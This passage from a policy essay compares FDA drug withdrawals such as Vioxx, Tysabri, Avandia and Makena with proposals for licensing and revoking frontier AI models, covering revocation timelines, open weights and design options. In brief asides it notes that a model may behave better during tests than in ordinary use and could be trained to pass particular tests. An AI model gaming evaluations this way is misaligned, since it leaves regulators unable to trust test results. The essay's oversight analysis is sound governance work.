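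Carpenter also warns against treating the FDA as a single actor. In *Science and Politics FDA*, an interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, he said that the agency has "sharp internal disagreements" and that officials debate what would count as a credible course of action. That describes the dispute between Graham and his managers better than the idea that the whole FDA wanted to protect Vioxx. His point about credibility also suggests that the failed attempt to remove midodrine weakened the FDA's later threats, because companies have less reason to believe an agency that has threatened withdrawal and backed down.

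Carpenter's theory can explain too much, because the FDA could be protecting its reputation for good approvals when it delays a withdrawal and its reputation for vigilance when it acts. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised Carpenter's book as history but found it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. Predicting a withdrawal would require knowing in advance which audience mattered most to the officials in charge. Reputation is a plausible cause of delay, but the drug cases do not show how much delay it causes.

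### All-or-nothing remedies

A regulator may hesitate if its only choices are to leave a drug alone or remove it from everyone. Comparing cancer with other diseases gives this idea some support. Of the 16 cancer uses that failed a completed trial, 10 had lost their approval by July 2021, compared with one of eight outside cancer. Most of the cancer drugs had other approved uses, so they stayed on the market and doctors could still prescribe them off-label. Outside cancer, 89 percent of the accelerated approvals were for new drugs, which would usually have left the market entirely.

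Other explanations are possible. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by an advocacy group, suggests that the FDA and companies have more practice with accelerated approval in cancer, and that finding patients for trials is harder in rare diseases. Large cancer companies also bring the FDA new applications every year and may not want to quarrel with it over a minor use of a drug.

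Partial remedies have often worked when the FDA could identify the patients at risk. Elevidys's revised label excluded boys who could not walk and kept the treatment available to those who could. Companies have also proposed narrower labels to delay a full withdrawal, as Covis and Oncopeptides did with patient groups they had picked after seeing their results. A partial remedy speeds up the process only if there is good evidence about which patients to exclude.

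### Stopping sales before the argument ends

In the fastest removals, sales stopped while people were still arguing. Merck, Lilly and Oncopeptides stopped selling their drugs by choice or at the FDA's request. Califano suspended phenformin, and the FDA suspended Ixchiq. In the slow cases, the company kept selling until the final decision.

Whether the product stays on sale during the procedure seems to matter more than how long the procedure takes. Pepaxto's case went on for more than two years after American sales had stopped, so the delay did much less harm than it would have with the drug still on sale. AI models fit the pattern too, since Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 within hours and negotiated afterward.

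Withdrawing a drug before investigating a warning can deprive patients of a useful treatment if the warning turns out to be wrong or exaggerated, or if the drug is worth its risks for some of them.

### Lotronex, Tysabri and Avandia

The best defense of slowness comes from drugs that regulators or companies removed or restricted and then allowed back.

The FDA approved Lotronex in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhea. Some patients developed ischemic colitis, in which the bowel loses part of its blood supply, and others developed constipation severe enough to need surgery. Several patients died. In August the Health Research Group, which had also petitioned over phenformin, asked the FDA to remove the drug. Its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it on November 28, after less than ten months on sale.

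Many women then told the FDA that nothing else had let them lead a normal life. In June 2002 the agency allowed Lotronex back at half the original starting dose, for women with severe symptoms who had not improved on other treatments. Doctors had to enroll in a program to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement that explained the risks. The drug had been too dangerous for the many people with mild symptoms, but the smaller group with severe symptoms had good reason to accept the risk.

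Tysabri greatly reduced relapses in people with multiple sclerosis, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. One had died. Investigators soon found a third case, in a patient who had taken Tysabri for Crohn's disease.

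The companies used the suspension to re-examine more than 3,000 people who had taken Tysabri in trials. They found no further confirmed cases of PML, which put the risk at roughly one in 1,000 over about a year and a half of treatment. An advisory committee unanimously recommended bringing the drug back, and it returned in June 2006 with strict monitoring. Doctors later got a blood test that helps identify patients at lower risk.

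Patients with multiple sclerosis went without Tysabri for 15 months, and some of them probably had relapses that it would have prevented. The women who needed Lotronex waited 18 months. Permanent withdrawal would have harmed both groups much more. But both cases support making removal reversible more than they support making it slow. If Biogen and Elan had kept selling Tysabri while they investigated, thousands of new patients would have started it before anyone knew whether the risk was one in 1,000 or one in 50.

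Avandia is a stronger case for waiting. GlaxoSmithKline had sold this diabetes pill since 1999, and by 2006 it was one of the company's biggest products. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that patients on Avandia had 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack, but the lower end of the confidence interval was an increase of only 3 percent. Most of the trials were small and short, and their investigators had not set out to count heart attacks.

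An FDA committee agreed in 2007 that Avandia probably raised the risk but voted 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. In July 2010, 12 of a second committee's 33 members voted for withdrawal, 10 for tight restrictions, 7 for stronger warnings and 3 for no change, while one abstained. That September the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it.

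The main evidence on the other side was RECORD, a trial of about 4,400 patients that compared Avandia with older diabetes drugs. Critics distrusted it because doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking, which could have affected the reporting of heart attacks. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which later reassessed the Tavneos trial for Amgen, re-examined the records and got much the same result as the original investigators. In November 2013 the FDA concluded that Avandia had not shown a higher risk of heart attack than the older drugs, and lifted most of the restrictions.

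If the FDA had withdrawn Avandia in 2010, it would have relied on evidence it no longer found convincing three years later. But the new analysis did not prove the drug harmless. RECORD's original estimate was compatible with anything from 20 percent fewer heart attacks to 63 percent more, and nobody disputed that Avandia could cause heart failure. Patients also had a close substitute, Actos, so the restrictions did little harm to most of them. They hurt GlaxoSmithKline much more, because doctors had largely stopped prescribing Avandia and did not go back to it when the FDA changed its mind.

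## What the drug cases imply for frontier AI licenses

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licenses AI work above a certain scale of capability and "can take that license away." Researchers have since studied how FDA-style regulation might apply to AI, but they have written much more about granting licenses than about revoking them.

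### Proposals for revocation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) proposes a detailed plan adapted from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and a test for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify where and how the developer could deploy it, and might require emergency shutdown procedures. The developer would then report incidents and help the regulator retest the model as new techniques appeared.

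Under Salvador's proposal, if an inspection found a problem, the regulator could fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the model's certificate. He gives no timetable or hearing procedure for this stage. He sees no need for regular renewal, because AI capabilities advance so quickly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends that regulators compel developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model if it causes harm or if someone misuses or steals it. Companies that build products on the model would have the same duty. These decisions would follow standardized criteria, and websites that host models for download would have to take down dangerous ones. The institute left open whether recalling a model is feasible and how a regulator would enforce a recall.

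Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of reputation helps explain the FDA's reluctance to reverse itself, co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which describes approval as reversible "at least in fact," because the FDA can remove a drug later. Midodrine's history suggests this is optimistic when users object and the evidence is incomplete. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by contrast, describes a "significant drop" in the FDA's ability to act once a drug is on the market, and treats the power to refuse entry as the agency's main source of strength. The institute does not take a position on whether AI needs its own agency.

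Two recent bills would give the federal government a larger role. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the Department of Energy would run the tests and draft a plan for permanent oversight, and that violators would face steep daily fines. An author at MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction risk from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for governing the technology. Congress had not enacted the Senate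 bill by February 2026. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI.

A law that bans deploying a model before it passes a test also has to specify what grounds are enough to revoke permission later, who decides, and whether the developer can keep operating while it contests the decision. Daily fines could discourage a developer from ignoring a revocation, but they would have no effect if a court let it keep operating during its appeal.

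### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Drug regulation depends on the product staying the same after approval, which may not be true of frontier AI. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA knows what it has approved and can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Developers and their customers can change an AI model after its release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product, and whether evidence about one version applies to another. A developer facing revocation could argue that the regulator had tested an old version.

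Regulators also know roughly what to look for in a drug. Researchers have measured liver damage for decades and know how often it leads to a transplant or death. With AI, a regulator may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be dangers nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model, to the stress tests that financial regulators use. Such tests took place before the 2008 crisis, but the testers had not considered a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

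A regulator also has to see what developers are doing. Even the FDA struggles to monitor companies after it approves their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 that found companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but there is no similar workforce for AI developers.

Finally, a license means little if developers can avoid it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it would be hard to hide, but deployment is harder to police. Salvador rates secret deployment among the most serious obstacles to his plan. A developer might use an unlicensed model inside the company, or show the regulator one model and sell another. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests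 but not on the road.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and testing methods for AI may improve through lighter rules on reporting and evaluation. They admit that under this gradual approach, the worst harms could arrive before regulators have learned how to prevent them.

Their doubts apply to revocation as much as to approval. A regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe enough to approve will also have trouble proving that it is too dangerous to keep on the market. For ordinary drugs, the FDA addressed this problem by placing the burden of proof on the company at both approval and withdrawal. An AI licensing law could do the same, but the regulator would still need some evidence to open the case, as the court required in *Hess & Clark*.

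### How removing a model differs from removing a drug

A developer can switch off a hosted model centrally because it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that developers who host their models keep a great deal of control over them and can usually correct problems.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. A regulator could stop the developer from distributing more copies and order hosting sites to delete theirs, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using, changing and sharing them. Unlike leftover pills, these copies do not run out or expire. Revoking a license to release weights would therefore do little once many people had the files, and the same is true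 if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, whereas an AI model can harm people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The AI Now Institute stresses that employers, banks and police forces often use AI to make decisions about other people, who may not know about it and cannot opt out.

Slow drug withdrawals did less harm because users had their own reasons to stop, but this protection is missing when an AI model harms people other than its users. Many doctors and patients gave up Makena after its failed trial because they had no reason to want a drug that did not work. A criminal who uses a model to break into computers has no similar reason to stop, and an employer may be happy with a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. Warnings and consent forms, which allowed Lotronex to return, also work poorly when someone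 other than the user bears the risk. Satisfied customers would be easy to find for a hearing, but the people harmed might not know that a model was involved.

AI also has no agreed equivalent of a confirmatory trial. The FDA could check whether babies in PROLONG, Makena's second trial, were healthier with the drug than with placebo. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not claim anything about them that is specific enough to test in a trial. The institute recommends that regulators demand evidence of benefit as well as safety, but experts would first have to agree on what a model should achieve in each use.

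Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a model shows no dangerous failure in *n* independent and representative trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. Automated tests might reach that number, but hostile users look for unusual inputs, so their attempts would not resemble a random sample. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, but this can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than it can prove that the model is safe.

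### A 913-day procedure and a 174-day product

OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT 174 days after releasing it. Makena's withdrawal took 913 days from the initial proposal. If a regulator had proposed revoking GPT-5.5's license on its release day and moved at the same pace, the decision would have come two years after the model's removal. If each successor had also lasted 174 days, customers would by then have been using the sixth model in the series.

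The faster drug cases would not have solved this problem. Pepaxto's withdrawal took 231 days and the European decision on Tavneos took 187. Even phenformin, the emergency case, stayed on general sale for 184 days after the petition to suspend it.

A model's short life limits the harm it can do, provided the danger ends when the model is retired. But developers often build successive models with similar methods and data, so a new model may share the old one's flaw. The regulator would then have to start again unless its case against the old model could carry over to the replacement. A developer could even end a case by retiring the model a few months early, much as drug companies give up approvals to avoid a formal ruling.

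GPT-5.5 is one model in one product, and others last longer. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for most of 20 months, and OpenAI kept it available to software developers after that. Businesses that have built a particular model into their own systems are the most likely to resist a revocation, and they may keep using that model long after the public has switched to newer ones.

### Model, developer or class?

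A license for each model would most closely resemble a drug approval. The regulator could judge specific evidence and remove one product without affecting the developer's others. Salvador chooses this option, which requires a rule for deciding when a changed model needs a new license. He would let developers make safety fixes while a model stays in use, with the regulator repeating a sample of tests if the changes were large. But such a license would be a poor basis for a long case, as GPT-5.5's short time in use shows.

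A license for the developer would outlast any one model. It also suits problems that lie in a company's behavior, such as hiding test results or neglecting security. ChemoCentryx's failure to disclose its first analysis of the Tavneos trial gave the FDA evidence about the company as well as the drug. But revoking a leading developer's license would shut down every product that depended on it, so officials would hesitate to do it and the threat might not be credible. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove one developer's products, even though it had other suppliers.

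The regulator could also license a class of models, such as all those whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses exceeds a certain level. It could then act on a flaw that several models shared without proving it separately against each developer. The FDA has similarly proposed withdrawing a brand and its generic copies together. But acting against a whole class can punish a developer that has fixed the flaw, and it removes the substitutes along with the original. Midodrine's defenders were so effective partly because the FDA proposed to withdraw every version at once.

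The best arrangement is probably a license for the developer, with separate permission for each model it deploys. The regulator could withdraw a model's permission over technical problems and revoke the developer's license only for serious or repeated misconduct. If it found a flaw in one model, it could require the developer to show that the replacement did not have the same flaw. Any action against a whole class of models should be temporary, because it would affect companies whose models nobody had yet examined.

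### The cost of a wrong approval

A simple formula shows why delay matters after a regulator has approved a model that it should have refused:

cost of a wrong approval = harm per month × (months to detect + months to remove)

"Harm" here means harm minus benefit, since a useful model may be worth some damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does $10 million of net harm a month, the regulator needs a year to discover this, and removal takes 30 months, as Makena's formal procedure did.

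| | Months to detect | Months to remove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 12 | 30 | $420 million |
| Faster detection | 3 | 30 | $330 million |
| Faster removal | 12 | 3 | $150 million |
| Both faster | 3 | 3 | $60 million |

Faster removal saves more in this example only because removal was the longer delay. For Makena itself, better follow-up studies would have helped far more than faster removal. The failed trial came 97 months after approval, and the drug left the market 49 months later. If the formal case had taken eight months, as Pepaxto's did, the drug's total time on the market would have fallen from 146 months to 124, or 15 percent.

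The formula assumes that harm stays constant, but harm can grow as a popular model gains users. If the harm were $1 million in the first month and grew by $1 million every month, it would total $903 million over 42 months, with $825 million of that falling in the 30 months that removal takes. Regulators therefore have a reason to stop a suspect product from spreading even before they are ready to remove it.

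The developer may also retire the model before the regulator acts. A model that was in use for 174 days and did $10 million of harm a month would do about $57 million of harm in total, whether the legal procedure took one year or three. A faster procedure would prevent none of that harm unless it finished within the 174 days, though it could prevent later harm if the model's successors had the same fault. Released weights, by contrast, have no clear date by which they would be out of use.

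The formula leaves out the harm from the opposite mistake, removing a good model. That harm is the benefit lost per month multiplied by the months until the model returns. A developer can restore a hosted model almost as quickly as it can switch one off, but customers may not come back, as GlaxoSmithKline found when the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia.

### Stricter entry or faster exit?

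Slow removal makes every wrong approval more expensive, so it strengthens the case for careful testing before approval. Suppose extra testing cuts the chance of a wrong approval from 10 percent to 5 percent but delays each model enough to lose $15 million of benefits. If a wrong approval costs $420 million, the testing saves an average of $21 million per model and is worth doing. If faster removal reduces that cost to $150 million, the same testing saves an average of only $7.5 million, which is less than the benefits lost to the delay.

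A regulator that can remove products quickly can set a lower standard for approving them. Accelerated approval relied on this trade-off, but patients got early access to drugs years before anyone knew whether the FDA could withdraw them quickly. An AI regulator should therefore relax its entry standard only after it has shown that it can remove a model from the market.

The history of drug law also shows the limits of relying on removal. Carpenter and Ezell note that the federal government gained the power to remove drugs in 1906, decades before it could stop them from entering the market. Salvador recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze and that nobody had tested for toxicity. A month later doctors reported deaths. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the medicine, but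 more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

Some AI dangers are more like that case than like Makena. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm might come from a single use, so multiplying a monthly rate by the length of a procedure would be pointless. Only controlling access beforehand could prevent that harm.

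Yet Carpenter and Ezell find the analogy between drugs and AI weakest for tests before deployment. Strict entry requirements could delay useful models for months and still miss the important danger. They could also make licenses harder to revoke, because fewer models would be licensed and customers without a substitute would fight a revocation.

Whether regulators prioritize faster withdrawal or stricter initial licensing should depend on the type of release and the type of harm. Faster withdrawal is the better priority for hosted models whose harms would build up gradually, because the developer can switch the model off and restore it if the regulator was wrong. Initial licensing has to be strict for released weights and for abilities that could cause a catastrophe in one use, since withdrawal would come too late. Many frontier models will need both, because they are hosted products with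 gradual harms and a few extremely dangerous abilities.

### Design choices

#### Licenses that expire

An expiring license would remove the incentive to delay that a permanent drug approval gives a company, because the developer would lose permission unless it produced evidence in time for renewal. Midodrine might have had its trials much earlier under such a rule.

None of the American drug cases involved an approval that expired, so they offer only indirect evidence about expiring licenses. The main objection to such licenses is that renewal can become a formality. Regulators who would not withdraw midodrine in 2010 might have renewed its license each time it ran out, for fear of the same protests. Renewals would also take staff away from investigating real problems. Salvador's argument that models change too fast to need renewal is somewhat persuasive for a chatbot that lasts six months,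 but it does not apply to a developer's license or to a model that businesses use for years.

#### Failure criteria fixed in advance

Makena's maker could hardly deny that its trial had failed, since the trial had specified its main outcomes beforehand. For the same reason, the FDA could reject the more favorable analyses that the makers of Makena and Pepaxto produced afterward.

An AI license could likewise state which results would lead to suspension. For example, the developer might have to stop serving a model if two independent teams bypassed its safeguards and used it to complete a defined type of cyberattack. The license should also count a missing test as a failure. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by never finishing the test, as many drug companies have done with promised studies.

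Fixed criteria cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and developers may train their models to pass the particular tests. The regulator would still need a general power to act on unexpected evidence. Criteria also do not guarantee action. For example, the FDA gave Avastin full approval for brain cancer after a trial that found no survival benefit. If officials want to keep a license in force after a failure, the law could require them to publish their reasons by a set date.

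#### No new users during a contest

Amgen could keep adding American patients while it contested the withdrawal of Tavneos. A freeze on new patients, like the one European regulators imposed, would have reduced Amgen's incentive to delay, and fewer people would have come to depend on a drug they might lose.

For AI, the freeze should cover existing customers' usage volume as well as new accounts, because a business customer could otherwise offer the model to millions of new people through its own product. Even a complete freeze would not protect outsiders from people who already had access, so it suits gradual harms and doubtful benefits but is a poor remedy for a model that criminals are actively misusing.

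Developers could fairly complain that a freeze punishes them before anyone has proved the case. In a market where models last six months, a long freeze could amount to revocation. The freeze should therefore end automatically after perhaps 60 days unless an independent official finds enough evidence to extend it.

#### A decision-maker separate from the approver

Having different officials decide on approval and withdrawal is meant to address David Graham's complaint about Vioxx, that officials who approve a drug are reluctant to admit a mistake. This need not make withdrawal slow, since an official from outside CDER, the FDA's drug center, decided the Pepaxto case in less than eight months.

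The evidence that approvers protect their own decisions is mixed. Richard Pazdur, for example, reversed his position on Avastin. Assigning revocation to a different official also has drawbacks, because that official has to learn the case and may understand the product less well. AI expertise is scarce, and a government may struggle to staff even one capable office. A reasonable compromise is to have the same technical staff supply evidence for both licensing and revocation, while an official who did not grant the license makes the final decision on revocation by a fixed date.

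#### Continuity plans for dependents

Phenformin's wind-down period made an emergency suspension easier to defend in court. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to work out how to replace Claude after the order to remove it.

A licensing law could require hospitals, utilities and other critical users to name a substitute in advance and practice switching to it. The developer would have to help them move their data and instructions. These users could then ask for a short exemption, and the model would not have to stay available to everyone else.

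The plans would cost money and might never be used. A substitute would be useless if it shared the fault that led to the revocation, so at least some plans should cover working without any frontier model. Developers might also cite unfinished plans as a reason for delay. Every month of wind-down adds to the harm, which matters more when it falls on people who get nothing from the model. In the example above, a six-month wind-down for all users would cost $60 million, as much as the entire error cost when detection and removal are fast.

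### Models already in use when a law takes effect

A licensing law would come after millions of people had started using frontier models. Congress faced the same problem in 1962, when it began to require proof that drugs worked. It gave the makers of the roughly 4,000 older drugs still in use two years to find evidence, and let the drugs stay on sale in the meantime.

The review took far longer than two years. The National Academy of Sciences' panels sorted drugs into grades, such as "effective," "probably effective" and "ineffective," and the FDA then had to turn those opinions into legal decisions. Companies could ask for hearings, and some went to court. The maker of Lutrexin was still litigating at the Supreme Court in 1973. In 1972, a federal judge ruled that the FDA was acting too slowly, and the agency had to follow a court-ordered timetable, with exceptions for some drugs that met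 a medical need.

By 1984, twenty-two years after the law passed, the FDA counted 3,443 products in the review. It had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. Nearly a third of the products had been on sale without adequate evidence that they worked, many of them for decades. But an immediate ban on everything unproven would have removed from the market more than 2,000 products that turned out to be effective.

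The review eventually succeeded partly because the panels judged drugs by class and the Supreme Court let the FDA refuse hearings to companies with no proper trials. Both ideas could help an AI regulator, which could set common tests for similar models and refuse hearings to developers that had not run them.

Frontier AI should in one respect be easier to bring under a new law than drugs were in 1962, because there are far fewer frontier developers than there were drug companies, and they replace their models so often that most of the old ones would disappear within a few years. The European Union has relied on something like this turnover by giving providers of older models until August 2027 to comply with its AI Act. A government could issue temporary licenses to existing hosted models that expire soonest for those with the most users or the most dangerous abilities.

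A long transition would still give developers a reason to release models before the law took effect, and to keep old ones running if the new tests were expensive. Congress could reduce that incentive by setting the cutoff at the date a bill was introduced instead of the date it became law. Whatever the cutoff, a regulator could refuse to license products built on models whose weights were already published, but the models themselves would remain in circulation, as unproven drugs did after 1962, except that no final order could remove them.
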